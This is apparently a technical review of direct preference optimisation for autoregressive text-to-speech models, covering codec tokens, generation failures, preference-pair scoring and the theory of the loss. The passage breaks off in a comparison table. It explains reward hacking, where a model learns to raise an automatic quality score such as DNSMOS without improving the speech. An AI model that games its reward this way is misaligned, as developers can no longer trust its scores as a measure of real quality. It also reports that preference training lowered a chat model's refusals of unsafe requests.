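# Direct preference optimisation of autoregressive speech models: data requirements and failure modes

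## Speech as tokens and learning from preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) tunes a generative model on pairs of outputs, each with a better and a worse response to the same input. Rafailov and colleagues published it in 2023 for text language models. It carries over to speech because many text-to-speech systems are now language models. An autoregressive speech model generates one token at a time, conditioning each on the input and the tokens before it. These tokens represent short slices of sound instead of pieces of words. *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (2026) describes DPO as widely adopted for tuning text-to-speech models after pretraining.

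### From sound to tokens

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 or 24,000 for each second, with no natural boundaries at which to cut it into units. A neural codec supplies the units. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, describe the three parts that most codecs share. An encoder compresses the waveform into a much shorter series of vectors, one per frame. A quantiser replaces each vector with an entry from a learned list, the codebook, and the index of that entry is the audio token. A decoder turns the entries back into sound. Developers usually train all three together, with a loss that penalises differences between the original recording and the reconstruction. In the most common scheme the quantiser simply picks the nearest entry: for a vector $x$ and a codebook with entries $c_1, \dots, c_V$, the token is

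$$q(x) = \arg\min_i \lVert x - c_i \rVert^2 .$$

One entry out of a few thousand is a rough description of a slice of speech. Many codecs therefore use several codebooks in a row, a technique called residual quantisation. The first codebook gives the nearest entry, the quantiser subtracts that entry from the vector, the second codebook encodes what remains, and so on. The decoder receives the sum. Early codebooks thus tend to hold the coarse outline of the sound and later ones the detail. The price is a longer description, as the figures that Guo and colleagues collected make plain:

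| Codec | Codebooks | Frames per second | Codes per second | Entries per codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavTokenizer (lower rate) | 1 | 40 | 40 | 4,096 |
| Mimi | 8 | 12.5 | 100 | 2,048 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 8 | 50 | 400 | 1,024 |
| EnCodec (all codebooks) | 32 | 75 | 2,400 | 1,024 |

Ten seconds of speech come to 400 tokens in the first row and 4,000 codes in the third. A single codebook produces one sequence of tokens, much like text. With several codebooks, the designer has to choose the order in which the model predicts the codes of a frame. The system in *Speak, Read and Prompt* (2023) predicts all three codes of one frame and then all three of the next, which gives 150 tokens per second. Other designs use a large network to step from frame to frame and a small one to predict the codes within each frame. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) describes a hybrid in which the standard DPO loss applies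 to only one codebook, because a different kind of generator (flow matching, which gradually turns noise into sound features) produces the rest.

Tokens also differ in what they record. Acoustic tokens come from a codec built for faithful reconstruction, so they have to preserve everything audible, including the speaker's identity and the background noise (*Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, 2025). Engineers make semantic tokens by taking a network that learned to represent speech for tasks such as recognition and clustering its internal features into a few hundred or a few thousand groups. These tokens keep the linguistic content and drop much of the rest, so they can be very compact. The system in *Speak, Read and Prompt* needs only 25 semantic tokens per second.

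Semantic tokens are better thought of as a loose phonetic transcript than as a record of meaning. In *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared how far apart four codecs place synonyms such as "big" and "large" and near-homophones such as "accept" and "except". All four preserved far more information about sound than about meaning. One of them was Mimi, whose first codebook is trained to match the features of a general speech-representation network and is usually called semantic. In some systems, the autoregressive model emits only semantic tokens and a separate decoder adds the voice. Preference tuning the autoregressive model in such a system should affect wording and timing much more than timbre or recording quality.

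### Continuing from a text and a voice

Two systems set the pattern, according to *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026): AudioLM, which continued a stretch of speech coherently by predicting its next tokens, and VALL-E, which treated text-to-speech as the same problem and could imitate a new speaker without further training. Write $x$ for the input, meaning the text to be spoken and a voice prompt, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the utterance. The model, $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, assigns the whole utterance the log-probability

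$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The voice prompt is typically a few seconds of the target speaker together with a transcript. The model receives that transcript, the new text and the tokens of the clip, and continues the clip in the same voice. Some systems, such as Qwen3-TTS, an open system released in 2026, can also work from a speaker embedding, a single vector that summarises a voice and needs no transcript. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) found that the clip with transcript reproduced timbre more closely when the recording was clean, while the embedding reproduced timing more closely.

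At each step the model produces a probability for every entry in the codebook, and the software draws one entry at random according to those probabilities. The utterance ends when the software draws a special end marker. Because the draws are random, the same text and voice give a different utterance on every run, some good and some flawed. Preference pairs usually come from these different utterances.

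### How generation goes wrong

Autoregressive speech models characteristically skip, repeat and invent words. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) traced the large errors to how a model keeps its place in the text. In Qwen3-TTS and a second system, VoxCPM2, a few attention heads (components that weigh which parts of the input matter at each step) track the model's position in the text as it speaks. In a skip, this position jumps ahead and ten or more words go missing. In what they call a hallucination, it stops advancing and the model produces twenty or more words that do not match the text. Both errors are more likely in longer texts. For the smaller Qwen3-TTS model, the average share of wrong words rose from 2.7% on texts under 500 words to 16.6% on texts of 1,500 words or more.

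Models can fail on short texts too. In *Repetition, Not Length*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) had six models read sentences that repeat one word many times ("The dog was very, very, very big") and paired each with an equally long control with no back-to-back repeats. With six or more repetitions, the models rendered 18.2% of the repeated sentences exactly, compared with 94.3% of the controls. Some outputs stopped early and others looped. A mistake in the voice prompt's transcript can cause similar problems. When Baroudi and colleagues replaced one word in the transcript, the share of Qwen3-TTS outputs flagged as suspect, based on duration alone, rose from 1.1% to 14.4%. In an audit, only about half of the flagged clips contained a real error, so the increase is more informative than the percentages themselves.

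Stalling and failure to stop are the same problem extended over time. *HALL-E* (2024) reports that VALL-E repeated breaths and filler sounds on utterances of a minute or more, which made its output too long. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) describes a more severe case, in which speech becomes incoherent after a certain point and never recovers.

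The voice can also drift while the words stay correct. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) identifies gradual loss of the target voice, rather than wrong words, as the main limit in speech of up to about an hour. *Prosodic Boundary-Aware Streaming Generation for LLM-Based TTS with Streaming Text Input* (2026) reports that a baseline that generated long speech in overlapping pieces kept its word errors near 8%, while its similarity to the prompt voice fell from 0.57 to 0.22.

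### Why next-token training leaves these errors in place

Pretraining maximises the log-probability above on real recordings. At every step the model predicts the next token from the true preceding ones. It never continues from its own output, so it doesn't learn to recover from a badly sampled token. This mismatch between training and generation is called exposure bias. It cannot fully explain loops and skips, although researchers often blame it for them. If errors simply accumulated with length, the controls in the repetition experiment would have failed about as often as the repeated sentences, but they did not. F5-TTS, which does not generate token by token, also showed this difference in failure rates.

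The pretraining loss also does not measure what listeners care about. It adds up prediction errors over all tokens with equal weight. A slightly unusual breath and the token at which the model loses its place in the text each count as one term among hundreds, though only the second ruins the sentence. *GenTSE* (2025), which applies DPO to extracting one speaker's voice from a mixture, justifies going beyond likelihood on the grounds that token-level objectives do not strictly follow perceived quality. The model's confidence does not reliably reveal the errors either. The GFlowNets study found that some repetitions and deletions came with high uncertainty, but in others the model grew more certain as it went wrong.

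Pretraining data also contain only correct speech, recorded from people reading aloud, so nothing in them marks a loop as worse than any other unlikely sequence. A preference pair in which the loop is the rejected output adds this information.

### The DPO loss

DPO starts from a model of how comparisons come out. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every utterance $y$ for input $x$ has a hidden quality score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

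$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts.

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate network to estimate $r$ and then trains the model to earn a high reward without straying far from its starting point. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out how DPO reaches the same objective without the reward network. The objective is

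$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and over utterances that the model generates. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model $\pi^*$ takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

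$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

No one can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over every possible utterance. But it is the same for both members of a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the observed preferences as probable as possible yields the DPO loss:

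$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen utterance, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is now the average over the pairs in the training set. The quantity $m$ is the margin, which is the change in the chosen utterance's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected utterance.

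In an invented example of a preference pair, the chosen utterance lasts four seconds, or 160 tokens at 40 per second, and the rejected one repeats a phrase and lasts five seconds, or 200 tokens. In a training step on this pair, the software feeds each sequence, with its text and voice prompt, through the current model and the reference model, and adds up the tokens' log-probabilities under each model. With eight codebooks at 50 frames per second, the same procedure would add up the log-probabilities of 1,600 codes for the chosen utterance.

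Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −480 to the chosen utterance and −590 to the rejected one. At the first step the current model is identical to the reference, so the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Some steps later the current model assigns −476 and −596. The chosen utterance has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 6, so the margin is 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that *EmpDPO* (2026) uses to teach a model to stress particular words, the scaled margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313.

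The update then follows the gradient

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is again the margin. Moving against it pushes towards the tokens of the chosen utterance and away from those of the rejected one. The factor in front shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 10 and $\beta = 0.1$ it has fallen to 54% of its starting value, whereas with $\beta = 0.01$ it would still stand at 95%, and for this reason a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference. The step involves no new audio and no listening. It also treats each utterance as a unit, so the push against the rejected recording covers the words it got right along with the phrase it repeated. Nor does a growing margin settle what happens to each of the two probabilities taken separately, which is a matter for the theory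 of the loss.

### Making the pairs

Human judgements of speech are slow and expensive to collect, so most pairs come from automatic scoring. *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* shows the simplest version of this pipeline. The pretrained model generates $K$ utterances for one input, and a speech recogniser transcribes them all. The utterance with the lowest error rate becomes the chosen one, and the utterance with the highest becomes the rejected one. Repeating this over many texts and voices produces a dataset for DPO. This is offline training, in which the pairs stay fixed while the model changes. Online training instead scores new samples from the model as it trains.

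Developers choose preference pairs in different ways. *JoyVoice* (2025) pairs every sample that has no character errors with every sample that has some, so seven clean samples and three flawed ones yield 21 pairs instead of one. This uses more of the generated audio, but it treats a single wrong character the same as a collapsed sentence. *LatinX* (2025) is stricter. It generates five candidates per text and keeps a pair only if both candidates meet a minimum quality and one has both fewer word errors and higher speaker similarity than the other.

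*EmpDPO* likewise sets minimum standards for both members of a pair, so that a rejected utterance is acceptable speech with the wrong emphasis rather than a broken recording. *Voxtral TTS* combines even more criteria, including steady loudness and language-model judgements. All these rules depend on a few automatic scores.

### The scores and what they leave out

Word error rate (WER) compares a recogniser's transcript of the generated speech with the intended text. If the transcript has $S$ substituted, $D$ deleted and $I$ inserted words, and the text has $N$ words,

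$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters, and is the usual choice for languages such as Chinese and Japanese. Both metrics detect skipped and invented text well, but they don't measure intonation, pacing or voice, and they count a wrong article as heavily as a wrong name. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that models trained directly to lower WER tend to speak in a monotone.

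The recogniser also makes mistakes. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, ran one on human recordings and found that it missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones. A pair built around an unusual name may therefore reflect the recogniser's weakness rather than anything about the speech. A recogniser that strongly favours likely text can also hide speech errors by transcribing what the speaker should have said. Loops are especially hard to transcribe. In the repetition study, the widely used recogniser Whisper returned no text for 60 of 108 test recordings of repeated phrases, and in the other 48 it typically recovered a quarter of the repetitions. A simpler recogniser without a built-in language model counted the repetitions correctly.

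Speaker similarity is scored using a network trained to tell speakers apart. The network turns the generated clip and the voice prompt into embeddings $a$ and $b$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, tested what such embeddings contain by trying to predict measurable features of a voice from them. Pitch range and timbre were easy to recover, but speaking rate, rhythm and variation in pitch were not. The embeddings also reflected factors unrelated to identity, such as background noise, equalisation and clip length, so a candidate could get a higher similarity score for reproducing the hiss of the prompt recording. Averaging over a whole clip also hides brief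 failures. Wang and colleagues therefore scored eight-second windows and took the lowest score, which exposed momentary switches to another voice.

In a listening test, people rate speech clips from 1 to 5, and the average is the mean opinion score (MOS). Networks such as UTMOS, DNSMOS and NISQA replace the test by predicting that average from the audio alone. They detect noise and distortion well but judge delivery poorly. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) synthesised Japanese sentences with the pitch accents swapped, an error that can change which word a listener hears. Ratings from fifteen native speakers fell from 4.00 to 2.16, while none of the six predictors' scores changed by more than 0.1. The predictors had not been trained on Japanese speech, which may explain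 part of the failure, but developers routinely apply them across languages.

Small differences in quality are also hard to detect. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) notes that most quality predictors struggled to rank strong systems in a 2024 public challenge. Samples from one good model are likely to be at least as close in quality as those systems were.

Predictors' scores can also depend on features that matter little to listeners. When Takagi and colleagues shifted the pitch of the same recordings up and down, DNSMOS gave higher scores to lower voices (a correlation of −0.72 with pitch), while listeners' ratings hardly depended on pitch (0.11). If pairs were chosen by such a score alone, the lower-pitched of two equally good candidates would tend to be preferred, and DPO would train the model to produce lower-pitched speech. Raising the score without improving the speech, or while harming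 it, is called reward hacking.

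## Theory: what the DPO loss controls and what it leaves free

DPO could damage a speech model even if every pair were labelled correctly. The loss controls how far apart the probabilities of the two utterances in a pair move. The network, the data and when training stops determine the pair's overall probability and which other utterances become more or less likely.

### The gradient

Write $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the changes in the chosen and the rejected utterance's log-probability since the start of training. The margin is then $m = \Delta_w - \Delta_l$, and the loss on one pair and its slope are

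$$\ell(m) = -\log \sigma(\beta m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta m}\right), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m).$$

The frozen reference model contributes nothing to the gradient of $m$, so the chain rule gives the gradient stated earlier, with $g_w$ short for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $g_l$ for its rejected counterpart:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w - g_l).$$

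Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a text model can degenerate if training leaves out the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$.

The loss depends on $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ only through the margin $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$. A margin of 10 can come from $\Delta_w = 4$ and $\Delta_l = -6$, as in the earlier example, or from $\Delta_w = -5$ and $\Delta_l = -15$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is 0.313 in both cases.

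The update does contain a push towards the chosen utterance, so one might expect its probability to rise anyway. But both utterances share the same weights, and the push away from one also moves the other. A small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, and to first order the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\delta\Delta_w \propto \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \delta\Delta_l \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2 .$$

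The margin changes in proportion to $\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The chosen utterance loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$, which requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected utterance's gradient to be larger. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine between them is 0.8. The chosen log-probability then falls by 0.6 units and the rejected one by 2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8.

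### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement. Training reduces the loss, but the average log-probability of the chosen responses ends lower than it began. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

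Their simplest experiment trained text models to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while several spellings of "Yes" became more probable.

The reason lies in how a language model scores its next token. It computes a hidden state $h$, a vector that summarises the context, and gives each candidate token $z$ the score $W_z \cdot h$, where $W_z$ is a vector belonging to that token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Its denominator is the same for "No" and "Never", so it cancels from the margin, and the gradient with respect to $h$ is proportional to $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Moving $h$ that way raises the score of any other token in proportion to

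$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}).$$

The two vectors both encode disagreement, so subtracting one from the other removes much of it, and the difference can point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues proved that this product determines which other tokens gain most. The proof assumes one pair of single-token responses, very small steps, and hidden states that training can move freely.

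For longer responses they derived a score from the same analysis, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). With $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of each response,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2 .$$

The score has the same form as the one-step condition above, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. It was tested by training three text models on sets of 512 preference pairs, with scores ranging from low to high across the sets. The probability of the chosen responses fell further with higher-scoring sets and rose with the lowest-scoring ones.

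Pal and colleagues had earlier attributed the fall to pairs that differ in only a few tokens. In 2024 they proposed a variant called DPO-Positive, which adds a term to keep the probability of the chosen response from falling. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the number of differing tokens did not predict the fall. Their theory agrees that similar responses are the risky ones, but similarity has to be measured using the model's internal representations.

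DPO can weaken the behaviour it is meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, to refuse unsafe requests, but the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training made one refusal more likely relative to the other, and compliant answers became more likely. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

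Speech pairs often have this structure, since two samples from one good model, with the same text and voice, may differ only in one mispronounced word. Displacement is therefore plausible in speech, but the theorem doesn't determine whether the probability would go to equally good renderings or to broken ones. Even in text, Razin and colleagues found it hard to characterise which long responses gain probability.

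### When a fall is harmless

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured how the fall in probability is spread across a response. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of most tokens changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction after DPO. (Losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) The token that fell most in each response typically lost about 10 nats. So a few outliers caused much of the fall, and most of the response was about as likely as before. They argue that this is why DPO can improve a model's output while lowering the probability of the examples it learns from.

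They trace the fall itself to the constant $Z(x)$ that cancels in the derivation of DPO. Probabilities over all responses must sum to one, so if both members of a pair fall, others must rise. The loss has no term that penalises this. Their remedy adds a penalty on changes in the pair's total probability,

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2 ,$$

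where $\bar\pi$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of comparisons won against GPT-4, after a correction for length, was 18.8% before training, 21.7% after DPO and 25.0% with the penalty. Displacement is therefore compatible with improvement, and in this case limiting it helped further.

There is also a reason to expect some fall in any successful training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point to an identity. If $y$ is a sample from the reference model, then

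$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta\big) \le 0 .$$

Any change to a model's output distribution lowers the average log-probability it assigns to responses sampled from the original model. This argument has been applied to text models already fine-tuned on the chosen responses, because fine-tuning makes those responses resemble the reference model's own output.

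The identity also applies to many speech datasets. If a developer samples two utterances per text from the reference model and labels the better one as chosen, the two together are ordinary samples from that model. On new texts, the average of $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ must then be zero or negative, so the chosen utterances can gain log-probability on average only if the rejected ones lose at least as much. This limit does not apply when the chosen utterances are recordings of real speakers, because those are not samples from the model.

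### Why certain preferences invite overfitting

The loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$ falls towards zero as the margin $m$ grows but never reaches it. If a model can rank every training pair correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by widening the margins, so no finite margin is optimal, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that under the Bradley-Terry model, the penalty for leaving the reference model weakens as preferences become more certain. If judges always prefer $y$ to $y'$, the Bradley-Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the optimal model then gives $y'$ a probability of exactly zero for every positive $\beta$.

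Small samples can make a preference look more certain than it is. If listeners prefer one utterance 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will all favour it in 51% of cases, and a single comparison always looks unanimous. Repeating the comparison does not help with automatic scores, because a fixed recogniser will normally pick the same winner from the same two files, however small the difference. In a preference set labelled by error rate, every preference therefore looks certain, even between utterances that listeners could not tell apart. This last point is an inference from the theory to speech, but it follows from how developers construct the labels.

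Azar and colleagues traced DPO's overfitting to how it values preferences. DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback both implicitly maximise $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that a judge prefers the response. On that scale, moving from 99% to 99.9% counts for more than moving from 50% to 90%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises $q$ itself, which cannot exceed 1. The resulting loss penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, so training stops widening a pair's margin once it reaches the target and narrows it if it overshoots. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO overfitted in a small synthetic test and IPO did not.

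Both probabilities can still fall when the loss has a fixed target, as in IPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves this with a three-response example. IPO fixes the ratio between the two responses in the data, but the third, unseen response can take any share of the remaining probability. If the reference model gives that response almost no probability, the trained model can minimise the IPO loss and still be arbitrarily far from the reference model in KL divergence.

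### Overoptimisation within a single epoch

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that preference training can start to reduce quality before the first pass over the data ends. They trained text models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss called SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. When $\beta$ allowed a large move, the best checkpoint typically came after about 25% of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. Models trained with IPO moved less at a given $\beta$ and deteriorated less.

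No pair had repeated by then, so memorising individual pairs cannot be the whole explanation. The authors point out that the pairs do not determine a unique solution. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The DPO loss is then minimal whenever the first two have equal probability. The model can assign half the probability to each, or almost none to either and nearly all to the third response, which no one has judged. They prove that conflicting preferences of this kind allow infinitely many such solutions. In a small simulated network trained on one preference, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences outside the data.

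Their measurements also showed that neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly had much relation to the quality of its summaries, so both are poor ways to monitor training. In a speech model tuned the same way, the margin could keep improving long after the best checkpoint, and detecting this would require evaluating newly generated audio.

### The bias towards length

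Length is one feature that text models overoptimise. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained on two datasets in which the chosen responses were slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogue, and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries). After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, well beyond the typical length in the data. The rewards implied by the trained model hardly depended on length for responses in the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward for the model's own new responses.

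In one dialogue run, the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers peaked within the first 10% of an epoch, by which time the answers were already almost twice as long. Park and colleagues' correction subtracts a price $\alpha$ per token from the reward, which changes the loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(\lvert y_w\rvert - \lvert y_l\rvert)\big),$$

with $\lvert y \rvert$ for the number of tokens. Pairs whose chosen response is longer then pull less. The correction kept lengths close to those of the starting model and let quality improve for longer. It does not cure overoptimisation in general: the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues still found the rise and fall in quality with it in place.

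Part of the sensitivity comes from the sum over tokens. If the model shifts every token's log-probability by the same amount $c$, the margin becomes

$$m = c\,(\lvert y_w\rvert - \lvert y_l\rvert).$$

If every token in the earlier pair of 160 chosen and 200 rejected tokens loses 0.25 nats, the chosen utterance loses 40 nats and the rejected one loses 50. The margin is 10, the same as in the example where the model had learned something, but here the model has not learned to tell the two utterances apart. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a formal proof that DPO is sensitive to length, and reports that its correction made text outputs 10–40% shorter.

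In speech, the direction of the bias should depend on the errors in the data. Loops and long silences make the rejected utterance longer, while skipped words make it shorter. If loops dominate, a general fall in token probabilities widens the margin, and displacement becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues saw a related pattern in text, where the rejected response was often the longer one in the pairs with the highest CHES scores.

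A spoken sentence also can't lengthen as much as a written answer, because the text fixes the words. Extra length would have to come from slower speech, longer pauses or repeated material. A dataset whose chosen utterances are slightly slower might therefore teach the model to speak too slowly. No one has yet shown that the doubling in length seen in text also happens in speech.

### From one token stream to many codebooks

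The algebra so far applies to audio unchanged, because it never refers to what the tokens represent. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, for example, add up the log-probabilities of all the speech tokens and the end marker, and leave out the text and the voice prompt. If a codec uses $K$ codebooks and the model predicts them one after another within each frame, the chain rule of probability extends the sum to

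$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \pi_\theta\big(c_{t,k} \mid x,\, c_{<t},\, c_{t,<k}\big),$$

where $c_{t,k}$ is the code from codebook $k$ in frame $t$, $c_{<t}$ stands for all codes of earlier frames, and $c_{t,<k}$ for the codes already predicted in the same frame. If the model predicts all the codes of a frame in parallel, the last condition drops out and the sum has just as many terms.

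Now suppose both utterances of a pair have 200 tokens. During training the chosen one loses 0.1 nats per token and the rejected one 0.3. Then

$$\Delta_w = -20, \qquad \Delta_l = -60, \qquad m = -20 - (-60) = 40 .$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled margin is 4 and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.018$, down from 0.693 at the start. The DPO loss on this pair is nearly zero, even though the chosen utterance has become $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times less likely.

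At $\beta = 0.01$, a margin of 40 nats gives a scaled margin of only 0.4 and a loss of about 0.51. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is still at 80% of its starting value, against 4% at $\beta = 0.1$, so training continues to widen the margin. Reducing the loss to 0.018 would take a margin of 400 nats. If the chosen and rejected log-probabilities kept falling in the same ratio, the chosen utterance would by then have lost 200 nats, or one nat per token. Vu and colleagues found that DPO damaged speech far more at $\beta = 0.01$ than at $\beta = 0.1$.

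The factor of 485 million may be less serious than it sounds. Vu and colleagues measured the log-probability that the speech model CosyVoice assigned to its own utterances before any preference training, and found it was about −2.5 nats per token. At that rate, a 200-token utterance has a log-probability near −500, so the model would almost never have produced that exact sequence even before preference training. Whether a listener hears a good rendering depends on the total probability of all the good renderings, and the log-probability of one of them is weak evidence of that total.

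The same 20-nat loss can also be distributed differently across the 200 tokens. Spread evenly, it reduces each token's probability by about 10%, which might slightly alter the delivery throughout. If instead two tokens lose 10 nats each, like the outliers that Im and colleagues found in text, and the other 198 are unchanged, the model would avoid a particular sound at each of two moments. That would be harmless if a neighbouring code sounds the same, but audible if the lost token is the end marker. Whether displacement in speech concentrates on a few tokens is an open question, and it cannot be determined from the sum.

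With 16 codebooks, the same 200 frames take 3,200 codes. If each code changes by the same amount as before,

$$\Delta_w = -320, \qquad \Delta_l = -960, \qquad m = 640 .$$

The results differ sharply from those for a single codebook:

| | Margin (nats) | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.01 | Chosen utterance less likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 40 | 0.018 | 0.51 | $e^{20}$ |
| 3,200 codes | 640 | about $10^{-28}$ | 0.0017 | $e^{320}$ |

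A value of $\beta$ therefore does not carry over from one tokeniser to another. With 3,200 codes at $\beta = 0.1$, the loss reaches 0.018 when chosen and rejected codes differ by an average of 0.0125 nats, instead of the 0.2 nats needed with a single codebook. The gradient from that pair would therefore shrink after a much smaller change per code. Matching the single-codebook loss at the same difference per code would require a $\beta$ 16 times smaller, about 0.006. This rescaling matches only the arithmetic, because codes from different codebooks are not equally predictable and their gradients differ.

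Flattening also changes what the margin consists of. Every code counts equally in the sum, and in this example 15 out of 16 belong to the later codebooks, which hold the finer acoustic detail. Two samples of the same sentence differ in thousands of these codes even when a listener hears only one word differ. The structure of the sum therefore suggests that the margin could grow largely through differences in breath and background noise, and only a little through the word that decided the label. One response is to concentrate the loss on the tokens where the error occurs. Another is to apply it to a single codebook, as *Voxtral TTS* does.

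### How the alternative losses differ

Most proposed replacements for DPO constrain something that DPO leaves free. They are easiest to compare using the scaled changes $u_w = \beta\Delta_w$ and $u_l = \beta\Delta_l$. Both are zero at the start of training, and in the 200-token example with $\beta = 0.1$, $u_w = -2$ and $u_l = -6$.

| Method | Loss on one pair | At the start | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
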